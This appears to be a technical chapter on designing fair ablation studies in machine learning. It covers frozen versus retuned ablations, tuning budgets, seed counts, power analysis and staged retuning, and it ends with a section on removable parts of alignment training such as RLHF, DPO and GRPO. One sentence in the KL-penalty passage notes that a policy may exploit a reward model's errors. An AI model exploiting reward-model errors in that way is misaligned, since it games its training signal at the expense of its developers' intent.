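They trained a model with 124 million weights at eight multiples of each optimiser's tuned learning rates, from 0.03 to 100. With well-tuned rates, the average loss over three seeds was 3.5592 for MuonAdam alone and 3.5546 for MuonAdam with Momo. The difference of 0.0046 is very small, though larger than the variation between seeds. The loss stayed below 3.65 at five of the eight multiples with Momo, but at only two without it. After a careful search for the learning rate, removing Momo barely raises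 the loss, but a developer who has to guess the rate would have good reason to keep it.

Another variant, MuonMax-Momo, had a tuned loss of 3.5779, which was worse than MuonAdam's, but its loss stayed below 3.65 at four of the eight multiples. On a model with 774 million weights, its loss remained between 3.13 and 3.24 while one of its two learning rates varied from 0.001 to 10.

These counts probably make Momo look somewhat better than it is. The tested multiples went up to 100 times the tuned rates but only down to about a thirtieth, and Momo protects against rates that are too high. The floor is also an extra hyperparameter, and it mattered most at high learning rates. Crawshaw and colleagues set it to 3.2, fairly close to the final loss, which a researcher starting a new task might not know. With a floor of zero, MuonMax-Momo still reached a loss of 3.61, compared with 3.58 with the floor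 at 3.2.

The study also shows how an uneven search can distort a retuned gap. In the first round, Crawshaw and colleagues tried learning rates for MuonAdam that were a factor of ten apart, and its best loss was 3.604. They then searched the Momo version's rates in steps of about a factor of three, and its best loss was 3.554. This gap of 0.050 was about eleven times the gap of 0.0046 in a later sweep, which used the finer steps for both methods and probably found a better rate for MuonAdam between those tried first. Concerns about the freedom retuning gives researchers are therefore justified, even when nobody intends to favour one method.

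### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose | Test |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a method needs a component | Retuned ablation |
| Predict the loss from removing a component when nobody will retune | Frozen ablation at the settings in use |
| Find a component that is safe to drop, at low cost | Frozen ablation at the full method's best settings, accepting only a small gap |
| Explain how a component works | Frozen ablations at several settings, plus a retuned one |
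| Choose a method for people who will use its defaults | Each method at its own best single configuration across many tasks |
| Find out whether a component makes tuning easier | The same sweep for both methods, reported in full |

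## How many trials and seeds does a fair comparison need?

Most of the tests in that table involve a search, so the researcher must decide how many configurations to try for each method and how many seeds to run at the settings the search selects. A method may stay badly tuned if it gets too few trials, and with too few seeds, chance variation can look like a benefit. The search also adds bias because it tends to select lucky runs.

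### What equal tuning can mean

In a retuned ablation, "the same search procedure" could mean the same number of trials, the same compute or the same ranges. Any of these can be unfair if the full method has an extra hyperparameter.

Giving both methods the same number of trials puts the full method at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, where the full method also had a strength to tune, it would need 55 random trials to match the reduced method's chance of finding a good configuration in ten. If the researcher allows 55, the final scores can be compared fairly, but they no longer reflect that tuning with the component takes more than five times as many trials.

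If both methods get equal compute and the component doubles the compute each run needs, the full method gets half as many trials. This is fair for someone choosing a method on a fixed budget, but the full method may then lose only because it had too few trials to be tuned well.

Equal search spaces, which give both methods the same range for every hyperparameter they share, work only if each range contains good values for both. A range centred on the full method's best learning rate may exclude the reduced method's best rate. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers also know better where to search for popular methods, and that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience has narrowed the ranges. The paper concludes that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

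A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still show that a method is better if that method had the smaller budget, because giving it more trials would not have changed the result. A researcher who believes a component is necessary can therefore give the larger budget to the method without it. If the full method still wins, its tuning budget can't be the reason.

### The best score as a function of trials

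Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number actually run. Suppose F(v) is the probability that one random configuration scores v or less. The best of n independent trials scores v or less only if all of them do, so:

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

The researcher estimates F from the trials already run, so the curve needs no extra training. If four trials score 60, 70, 75 and 80, the formula gives an expected best score of 75.3 for n = 2. This is slightly too low, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score over the six possible pairs of different trials gives 76.7. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the original estimate is biased and derives an unbiased one.

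Which of two methods has the higher expected accuracy can depend on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort sentences into five levels of sentiment, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network did with more. After 50 trials, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. A trial took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so ten trials of the network took about as long as 250 of logistic regression. Plotting expected accuracy against time instead of the number of trials would move the point where the two curves cross.

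They did use time in another comparison, which resembles an add-one-in ablation. It tested a sentiment classifier with and without ELMo, a pretrained model that represents each word in its context. Whether ELMo helped depended on the tuning budget. With less than two hours for the whole search, the classifier did best without ELMo. With six hours to a day, it did best with ELMo's weights frozen, and with ten days, it did best with those weights trained too.

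Readers often can't tell which part of the curve a published result comes from. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Only 10% reported the number of trials, and only 8% reported the ranges searched.

The curves are also uncertain, because a second random search would try different configurations. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared an LSTM with a simpler network on news classification, using two samples of 25 trials per method. The LSTM overtook the simpler network in only one of the samples. Lourie, Cho and He developed confidence bands that cover the whole curve with a stated probability, and they suggest treating the evidence as strong if the two methods' bands are separate along a substantial part of the curve.

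The same curves can show whether an extra hyperparameter is worth tuning. Lourie and colleagues ran 48 trials of the language model DeBERTaV3 with the number of epochs varying from one to four, and compared them with a search that fixed the number at the default of three. After adjusting for compute, they found weak evidence that the search did better with the number fixed.

### Luck in the winning run

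A search keeps the configuration with the highest score, and part of that score is luck. If every configuration is equally good and scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of five runs scores about 1.2 standard deviations above the true average, and the best of 50 scores about 2.2 above.

Giving the reduced method more trials than the full method can make a component that does nothing look harmful. Suppose both methods average 80 points, with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher runs the full method once at its published settings and tries 50 equally good configurations of the reduced method. The best configuration scores about 82.2 on average, so removing the component seems to add 2.2 points. The reduced method's best score beats the full method's score 50 times out of 51, since each of the 51 runs is equally likely to be the highest. Even if the component added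 two points, the reduced method would score slightly higher on average.

Careless retuning therefore understates the value of the component, whereas a frozen ablation overstates it. The 2.2 standard deviations are an upper limit on the inflation for 50 trials. If one configuration is much better than the rest, it wins whether or not it is lucky, and its score is hardly inflated. But Omi and colleagues found that seeds mattered about as much as settings among good configurations, so the inflation can be considerable when choosing between them.

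Giving both methods 50 trials cancels most of this luck if their scores are equally noisy, but some components make training more stable. If the standard deviation of the scores is one point with the component and two without it, luck inflates the best of 50 scores by up to 2.2 points for the full method and 4.5 for the reduced method. Comparing the two best scores would then make the component look less useful than it is.

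The remedy is to select a configuration for each method on some seeds, rerun it on new seeds and report only the new runs. Their average is an unbiased estimate of how well that configuration performs. This doesn't make up for a poor search, however, because the selected configuration may have won by luck and be worse than another one in the list.

### Tuning seeds and test seeds

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how much scores change on new seeds. They tuned up to 11 hyperparameters of PPO on Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm must swing itself upwards and lower scores are better. An automated search tool called DEHB found configurations that averaged 70.6 on the single seed used for tuning, but the same configurations averaged 341.3 on new seeds. If a researcher reported the full method on its tuning seed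 and the reduced method on new seeds, a component that did nothing could appear to improve the score by about 270 points.

The new seeds also changed which search looked better. Random search averaged 77.8 on its tuning seed, slightly worse than DEHB, but 136.8 on new seeds, much better than DEHB. Results varied widely between repeats of each search, with a standard deviation of 183 for DEHB on new seeds. But random search was still better on new seeds when both tools tuned on three, five or ten seeds, so the reversal is probably real on this task.

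Averaging over more tuning seeds makes each score more reliable but leaves less compute for trying other configurations. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, compared ways of spending 100 PPO training runs on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task where higher scores are better. They repeated each search 40 times and reran the best configuration from each search on 20 seeds. Random search reached 139.1 when it tried 100 configurations once each, 123.0 when it ran each configuration three times, and 105.7 when it ran each one five times. On a harder pendulum task, the number of repeats made no clear difference after 100 runs.

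When Eimer and colleagues used random search, tuning on three seeds gave better results on new seeds than tuning on one, but using more than three brought no consistent improvement. Both studies used small tasks. Together, their results suggest running each configuration at most a few times during the search and saving many more seeds for the final comparison.

Many seeds may be needed to rank methods correctly after a search for each task. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs for every configuration. They treated the ranking from all these runs as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs and counted how often the ranking came out wrong:

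| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Part of the difficulty is that some scores fall into two groups. With default settings, about 70% of DQN's runs on Cartpole scored around 20 and the other 30% around 250. Three runs would all come from the low-scoring group about a third of the time. Almost none of the runs scored near the average of roughly 90.

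Patterson and colleagues got much more reliable results by choosing one configuration per algorithm for all six tasks. They ran each configuration three times per task, for a total of 18 scores, and then evaluated the chosen configurations with 250 runs per task. All 10,000 simulated experiments gave the correct overall ranking, although rankings on individual tasks still varied. This design compares methods at their defaults rather than at settings tuned for each task. The four algorithms also differed more than a full method and its reduced version usually do, and smaller differences make methods harder to rank.

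### Luck in the test examples

A configuration can also win because it happens to suit the examples used to score it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much researchers gain by choosing settings using the test data. In each experiment, they trained one model with each of 30 random configurations, picked the most accurate on separate validation data and the most accurate on the test data, and compared the two on the test data. They ran 30 such experiments for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all.

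The average gain from choosing on the test data was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, depending on the architecture. It was 0.72 to 1.56 points on MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset, and 0.99 to 1.58 points on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. On CIFAR-10, both rules chose the same configuration nearly half the time. Most of the gains were smaller than the standard deviation between repeats of the whole procedure. Choosing every architecture's settings on the test data didn't change the rankings on these three benchmarks, except that two nearly equal architectures swapped places on MRPC.

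For an ablation, this suggests that choosing settings on the test data does little harm if the researcher does it for both methods. If only one method gets this advantage, the gap on a dataset like MRPC could be wrong by more than a point. The experiment used random search with 30 trials, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that a search that learns from earlier results might gain more. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of lucky seeds, because both rules chose from the same trained models and a model with a lucky seed kept its advantage under either rule.

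Searches over prompts for language models have the same problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. For each combination of subject and search tool, the winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference score. Some of that gap may be a real advantage, because the reference gives similar weight to every shortlisted prompt. The paper also reports scores for prompts selected on some questions and tested on others. Winners selected and scored on the same questions were only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than these, which is probably closer to the true inflation.

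Even inflation of this size can change a decision. For one model, the default prompt scored 19.6%, and the winning tuned prompt scored 21.4% on the questions used to select it. But the reference score for the tuned prompts was 19.3%, slightly below the default. An ablation that tunes one method's settings and runs the other at its defaults makes a similar comparison.

### How many runs to detect a difference

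Once the researcher has chosen the settings, the number of new seeds needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate this number with a power analysis. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

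Suppose each method's scores have standard deviation σ and the researcher runs each method n times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, d must be about 2.8 standard errors, because 1.96 of them are needed to reach significance and another 0.84 to do so 80% of the time. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 16σ² / d²

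With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 × 100 / 25 = 64 runs of each method. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points takes 256. For large differences, where the formula gives only a few runs, slightly more are needed.

Retuning can therefore greatly increase the number of seeds needed. If it halves the gap between two methods, detecting that gap takes four times as many runs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, PiSSA led plain LoRA by 3.14 points with frozen hyperparameters and by 0.22 after retuning. With their standard deviation of almost 0.8, three runs of each method would be enough to detect the larger lead, but detecting the smaller one would take about 210 of each.

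Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah that add exploration noise in different places. After five runs of each, the averages differed by 1,382 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. They calculated that a test with five runs per version would miss a real difference of this size 51% of the time, compared with 19% for ten runs. When they ran each version ten times, they found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

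Their calculation used standard deviations estimated from five runs, and such estimates are often too low. In another example, a researcher needs 17 runs but concludes from an unlucky five-run pilot study that seven are enough. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and then more final runs than the formula gives.

An ablation table with many rows also needs a stricter test. If ten components do nothing and the researcher tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each comparison needs more runs to detect the same effect.

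### Paired seeds and intervals

Running both methods on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs. If a seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, a favourable seed may help both methods, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared luck. If the two methods' scores have correlation ρ across seeds, then:

number of pairs ≈ 16(1 − ρ)σ² / d²

With a correlation of 0.75 between paired results, each method needs 16 runs instead of 64. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs if the results are uncorrelated, but it has almost no downside.

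Runs with the same seed can still get different random draws. Removing a layer can change how many random numbers the program uses for the starting weights, which changes every later draw. Using separate seeds for the weights, the data order and other random choices avoids this. In reinforcement learning, the two policies soon collect different data, so the correlation between the runs' results may be weak, and a pilot study can measure it.

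The researcher should report the gap with a confidence interval, which shows how large or small the component's effect might be. Patterson and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues (2021) among recent critics of how reinforcement-learning researchers use intervals and significance tests. Researchers often compute intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs. Colas and colleagues found that the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time with small samples, twice the intended rate, and advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

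Running more seeds at the two selected configurations doesn't account for luck in the search. A second search might select different settings and produce a different gap. The researcher has to measure this variation by repeating the whole search several times, as Hertel and colleagues did, or by using confidence bands like those of Lourie and colleagues.

### No difference detected, or shown to be small

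A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a component is dispensable. If a researcher runs each method five times, the standard deviation is 10 points, and the two averages are equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to 15 points. Even if the component adds 10 points, an experiment this small would probably miss it.

To call the component dispensable, the researcher has to show that removing it costs less than the stated tolerance. The whole interval must therefore lie below that tolerance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test also requires the interval to stay above the same margin on the negative side, which rules out a large improvement from removing the component. With a tolerance of three points, different intervals lead to these conclusions:

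| 95% interval for the retuned gap | Significant difference? | Is the component necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 2 | Yes | No |
| −1 to 1 | No | No |
| 2 to 6 | Yes | Undecided |
| −6 to 10 | No | Undecided |

Xin's result for scaled weight decay after retuning is undecided, because the interval for the gap excluded zero but included the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

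The formula for the number of runs also works for showing that a loss is small, with d as the tolerance minus the true gap. If the standard deviation is 10, the tolerance is five points and the component is useless, 64 runs of each method give an 80% chance of showing that it can be dropped. If the component is worth two points, d falls to three points, and the same chance takes about 178 runs of each method.

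DDPG originally explored with noise that was correlated over time, and later researchers replaced it with simpler, uncorrelated noise. To compare the two versions, Patterson and colleagues chose one configuration for each and ran it 30 times on each of 28 simulated control tasks. The original noise did better on only ten of the tasks. They concluded that the difference in overall performance was not meaningful even at the ends of the confidence intervals. The experiment is much larger than most ablations, but the main text gives no numerical margin for "meaningful", so readers with a strict tolerance have to check the intervals against it themselves.

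## How can a retuned ablation be made affordable?

An ablation table can take hundreds of training runs if every reduced method gets its own full hyperparameter search. A researcher can avoid most of these runs by doing a frozen ablation first and searching only where removing a component seemed to hurt performance. Reusing earlier searches and tuning on smaller models can reduce the compute further.

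### Fifty runs for every variant

The gate experiments in *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* show how much compute full retuning can take. The researchers tested nine variants of their method on 37,888 samples from the UK Biobank, a large collection of medical data, with a 50-run hyperparameter search for each variant. The searches took 450 training runs, not counting those for the final scores, which averaged three seeds on each of five data splits. The researchers also retuned the variants on their artificial dataset, but judged that doing so on a larger UK Biobank dataset of 486,400 samples would take too much compute.

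On the smaller UK Biobank dataset, the full method reached 68.2% accuracy and the nine variants reached between 63.1% and 67.1%. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The standard errors were between 1.0 and 2.4 points, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Three changes that lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.4 points on this dataset raised it slightly on the artificial dataset.

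The full method's score is the same as in the paper's main comparison, where each method had a search of 100 runs, so the full method may have had twice as many trials as the variants. The paper reports no results with frozen hyperparameters, so we can't tell how much the 450 runs changed the table.

### A staged procedure

A cheaper design spends compute only where it could change the conclusion:

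1. Tune the full method, then run a frozen ablation of every component at its best settings.
2. Set aside each component whose removal costs less than the tolerance, after allowing for noise.
3. For each remaining component, retune the reduced method's learning rate, then the hyperparameters that the component acts on directly.
4. If the gap is still above the tolerance, give the reduced method as large a search as the full method had.
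5. Rerun the selected configurations on new seeds and report those scores.

Setting components aside at this stage is safe because retuning can only shrink a gap measured at the full method's best settings. But each result applies only to removing that component by itself.

Noise limits how many components the researcher can set aside. With three seeds per method and a standard deviation of one point, an observed gap of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.3 points. That is narrow enough to show that the true gap is within a tolerance of three points, but not one.

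A large gap measured with frozen hyperparameters sometimes disappears after very little retuning. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) includes a small ablation of weight decay in language models, covering three architectures at two widths, with and without decay, at three learning rates each (36 configurations). In one of the wider models, the version with decay did best at the highest rate, 3.0 on the paper's scale, where its loss was 4.397. The loss without decay at that rate was 4.452. But the version without decay also reached 4.397 at a rate of 1.0, so trying the other two rates was enough to close the gap.

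In a narrower model, the version with decay had a loss 0.496 higher at the highest rate, but 0.007 lower when each version used its best rate. The paper gives one loss per configuration, so the 0.007 difference may be noise.

### Which hyperparameters to retune

The learning rate is usually the best hyperparameter to tune first. In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) searched for good learning-rate schedules on small linear regression, image classification and language modelling tasks. A schedule has a peak rate and a shape, which is how the rate rises and falls during training. As long as the shape included both a rise and a gradual fall, the peak rate mattered far more than the type of shape. They advise putting extra tuning effort into the peak rate before refining the shape.

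Their comparison doesn't show that the learning rate matters more than other kinds of hyperparameters, but *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. Wang, Wu and colleagues ranked training datasets by how well language models trained on them performed, and varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and length of training. The rankings were most sensitive to the learning rate, and even a small change to it could reverse the order of two datasets. In reinforcement learning, the learning rate is a less reliable first choice to retune, since Omi and colleagues often found another setting more important in tasks with continuous actions.

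The next hyperparameters to retune depend on what the component does. Removing a normalisation layer changes the scale of the activations, so the starting weights may need to change, as they did in De and Smith's 100-layer network. Weight decay affects which schedule shape works best. When Naganuma and colleagues trained an image classifier with a decay strength of 0.01, the training error was 40.6% with the schedule they had selected at that strength and 53.2% with the one they had selected without decay. An ablation of weight decay should therefore include the schedule in its second round of tuning.

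Retuning only the hyperparameters that mattered for the full method may not save trials. Stoll, Franke and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Across Developer Adjustments*, tested this approach on eight benchmarks in which a developer changes a machine-learning method and then has to tune it again. They measured each hyperparameter's importance in the old search and kept the less important ones at their old values. In a large share of cases, this partial search never matched a fresh search of all the hyperparameters, even with ten times as many trials.

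If a short search closes the gap, the researcher has found settings at which the method works without the component. But the right settings may lie outside the search if the gap remains. This is a serious limitation of any short search, including one over only the learning rate, and it is why the fourth step is a larger search.

### How to run the short search

A few learning rates spaced by factors of two, centred on the full method's best rate, are a good start. Equal ratios are a more natural spacing than equal differences because learning rates work by multiplication. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) model the loss near its minimum as a quadratic in the logarithm of the learning rate. The earlier invented example also used a quadratic, with the score falling by 1.5 points times the squared distance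 from the best rate, measured in doublings.

On that curve, a grid spaced by factors of two has a rate within half a doubling of the best one, so using the grid loses at most 0.4 points. A grid spaced by factors of ten could lose 4.1 points, which is more than many of the gaps researchers want to measure.

If the best result lies at the edge of the range, the researcher should extend the range until the best result falls inside it. In the weight-decay ablation above, the wider model with decay did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher one might have been better. Xin extended the range in this way in the study of Muon's weight decay, which took 81 runs on a single GPU, including six at the shared settings and 39 in the extended grid.

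Each method needs its own search. An adaptive search uses earlier scores to choose later trials. If a single adaptive search covers both versions, with the component as an on/off switch, it soon concentrates on whichever version is ahead and leaves the other poorly tuned. Fostiropoulos and Itti (2023), in *ABLATOR*, saw this when they searched over five optimisers. Random search tried each one about 20% of the time, but an adaptive search spent 76% of its trials on one of them and underestimated the others.

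The researcher should also run the full method at the settings selected for each reduced method. If the full method scores higher at any of these settings than at its own, its search missed better settings and the original comparison understated its score.

The final runs on new seeds are worth the compute because a search's top result is often partly due to luck. Naganuma and colleagues tested this in linear regression, where they could calculate the best possible schedule. The winners among 3,600 random schedule shapes seemed to beat it at first, but all of them were slightly worse than it when rerun with 1,000 seeds.

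### The cost for eight components

Suppose that a method has eight components and that the researcher has already tuned the full method with 50 trials. Removing five of the components makes little difference at frozen settings, and removing the other three looks costly. A short search closes the gap for two of those three, and the last one gets a search of 50 trials. The numbers of training runs are:

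| Step | Frozen table | Staged design | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen runs: 9 methods × 3 seeds | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Learning rate: 4 new values × 3 reduced methods | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Wider range: 2 more values × 2 reduced methods | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Second hyperparameter: 4 new values × 3 reduced methods | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Full method at the 3 new settings | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Searches of 50 trials | 0 | 1 × 50 = 50 | 8 × 50 = 400 |
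| New seeds: 10 for each method compared | 0 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 9 × 10 = 90 |
| Total | 27 | 148 | 490 |

The staged design takes about five and a half times as many runs as the frozen table, but less than a third as many as the full search. The number of runs saved depends on how many components the frozen ablation rules out. If removing each of the eight components appeared to hurt performance, and still did after the short search, the staged design would take more runs than the full search.

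Another option is to vary all the components and hyperparameters together at random, so that every run provides evidence about every component. Fostiropoulos and Itti studied 21 design choices for a model of tabular data this way, with 2,337 training runs across 11 datasets, or about 212 per dataset. With eight on/off components, 200 random runs would include about 100 with each component and 100 without it. But only about one run in 256 would contain all eight, so the runs would provide little evidence about the effect of removing one component from the full method. This approach is better suited to checking whether any good version of the method lacks a particular component.

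### Reusing an earlier search

A search for the reduced method can reuse what the full method's search found. Stoll and colleagues tested a strategy that tries the old method's best settings first and then searches as usual. On average, it reached a given score 1.2 to 2.6 times faster than a fresh search, measured in trials. The speedup was largest when the old search had been long and the target was a score that a fresh search typically reaches in ten trials. It was smallest for targets that typically took a fresh search 40 trials.

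When the change only removes a component, the first trial in this strategy is the frozen ablation itself, so each frozen run in the staged design can also serve as the first trial of a search.

They also tested a strategy that tunes only the hyperparameters a change introduces and keeps the old values for the rest. This strategy often failed to match a fresh search, even with ten times as many trials. A removal introduces no hyperparameters, so for an ablation the strategy leaves every hyperparameter frozen. However, most of the changes in these benchmarks were not removals, and the models were small networks, decision trees and similar methods, so the failure rate may differ for ablations of language-model training.

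### Tuning on smaller models

Running the search on a smaller model can save much more. In Xin's experiments, a run of the smallest model took about half an hour and a run of the largest took about 23 hours, so 45 small runs took as long as one large one. But the best settings may change with model size.

μParam, or μP, the rule tested by Wortsman and colleagues, is designed to keep the best learning rate the same as a model gets wider. *Let's Scale Step by Step* compared it with standard scaling in language models that use only some of their weights for each token. With μP, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found that the best learning rate for a model with 0.6 billion weights was also the best one tested for models with up to 30.7 billion. With standard scaling, the best rate shifted.

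To find which part of μP gives it an advantage over standard scaling, Kalra and Barkeshli identified four differences between the two and tested all 16 combinations across a range of learning rates. Most of the advantage came from the embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers. In their version of standard scaling, this layer's learning rate falls as the model gets wider, and the layer eventually learns so slowly that training becomes unstable. Keeping that rate constant gave standard scaling nearly all of μP's advantage.

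The component under test can also affect how well settings transfer. Kalra and Barkeshli found that weight decay made the relationship between model size, learning rate and loss more predictable. But when they increased the training data in proportion to model size, weight decay also made larger models more sensitive to errors in the predicted learning rate. A researcher who ablates weight decay should therefore check the transferred learning rate both with and without it.

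Even when transfer works well, it can introduce errors that are a substantial fraction of the gap that remains after retuning. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports a small drop in performance when a larger model uses the best learning rate from a model with 58 million weights. Xin measured a similar drop in the weight-decay study by predicting the best decay settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones. The predictions were too high by a factor of about 1.3 for ordinary decay and 1.5 for scaled decay. Using them increased the loss by 0.0014 and 0.0020 bits per byte, respectively, while the gap after retuning was 0.0051.

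Because both methods lost a similar amount, the gap at the predicted settings was still 0.0045. The gap would have been 0.0065 if only ordinary decay had used the predicted settings, and 0.0031 if only scaled decay had. Both methods should therefore get their settings the same way. The best settings for the largest model lay outside the range Xin tested, so the amount each method lost is approximate.

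Wang and colleagues propose avoiding the search by training small models at a very low learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets using a model with 125 million weights, then compared the ranking with one from a billion-weight model whose hyperparameters were tuned separately for each dataset. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small model was trained at an ordinary rate of 0.0003. When it was trained at a very low rate, their correlation was above 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings.

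Using a very low learning rate is risky for ablations of training methods. At such a rate, the result depends mainly on whether each step points in a useful direction, and the curvature of the loss hardly matters. That suits a comparison of datasets, but some components of a training method are useful because they allow larger steps. Bjorck and colleagues found no advantage from batch normalisation at a learning rate of 0.0001, so a researcher using this shortcut would have discarded it.

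### What to report and what to infer

A paper with a retuned ablation should report:

- the frozen and retuned gaps, with confidence intervals and the tolerance
- the hyperparameters searched, their ranges and the number of trials for each method
- the settings selected for each method, and whether any lie at the edge of the range
- which seeds the researcher used to select the settings and which for the final scores
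- how many runs failed, and why
- the model size used for tuning, if it differs from the final one

Runs may not fail at random. Fostiropoulos and Itti point out that larger models are more likely to run out of memory, so leaving out failed runs can make smaller models look better than they are.

If a paper reports only frozen results, what a reader can infer depends on which method the settings were tuned for:

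| Settings | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the full method | The component is probably dispensable on its own | Upper limit on what the component adds |
| Best for the reduced method | The component may add more after tuning | The component adds at least this much |
| Unknown, or copied from elsewhere | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

When the paper also shows how the full method's score varies with the learning rate, the reader can estimate whether poor tuning could explain a large gap. In the invented example, the frozen gap was 6.5 points, and the score fell by 1.5 points times the square of the learning rate's distance from its best value, measured in doublings. If the reduced method's curve has the same shape, tuning would account for the whole gap if the reduced method's best learning rate were √(6.5 / 1.5), or about 2.1, doublings away from the frozen one, which is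 about 4.2 times higher or lower.

A shift of that size is plausible for some components, since removing PPO's clipping lowered the selected learning rate by a factor of 5 to 7.5. It is less plausible for changes like scaled weight decay, where the best settings for the two methods differed by a factor of only 1.4. The estimate works best for modest gaps, because a method that diverges at high learning rates can lose most of its score after a much smaller shift.

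## What happens when parts of alignment training are removed?

Alignment training turns a model that has only learned to predict text into one that follows instructions and behaves as its developers intend. It usually combines several stages, penalties and normalisation steps, and researchers disagree about which of them matter. Retuning hyperparameters after removing one of these parts is harder than in the earlier examples, because the score used in training often only approximates what the developers want.

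### The usual recipe and its removable parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) generally has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. They then train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

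The last stage usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts away from a reference model. The reference is often the model as it was after the first stage. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL divergence between policy and reference

The penalty's strength, β, is a hyperparameter. Without the penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the policy that maximises this objective. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model assigns two answers the same probability and one has a reward one point higher, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1.

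Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. GRPO keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces PPO's critic, a network that predicts future reward, with a comparison between answers to the same problem. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, drops the KL penalty and adds several techniques, including a penalty on very long answers.

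| Removable part | What it does | Example of a method without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning stage | Teaches the model to answer before preference training starts | ORPO and ASFT, described below |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Scores new answers and trains the policy on the scores | DPO |
| KL penalty | Limits drift from the reference model | DAPO |
| Critic | Makes the gradient less noisy | GRPO |
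| Division by the standard deviation of rewards | Rescales the updates | Dr. GRPO |
| Length penalty | Lowers the reward for very long answers | GRPO |

### A one-stage recipe for mathematics

Researchers have developed some especially elaborate training recipes for small reasoning models. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether a much simpler recipe could match them. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems in a single stage, using GRPO with a constant learning rate of 0.000001 and no KL penalty. A program checked the final answers and rewarded the correct ones. They kept one newer technique, clip-higher, which raises PPO's upper clipping limit (here from the usual 1.2 to 1.28) so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.

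The simple recipe raised average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks from 37.65% to 54.87%. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe that started from the same model and changed its hyperparameters during training, reached 53.08%. The simple recipe scored higher on seven of the nine benchmarks and, by the researchers' estimate, used about half as much compute. With the same settings and a different starting model, it reached 64.32%, compared with 63.81% for a recipe that added partial solutions to the problems as hints.

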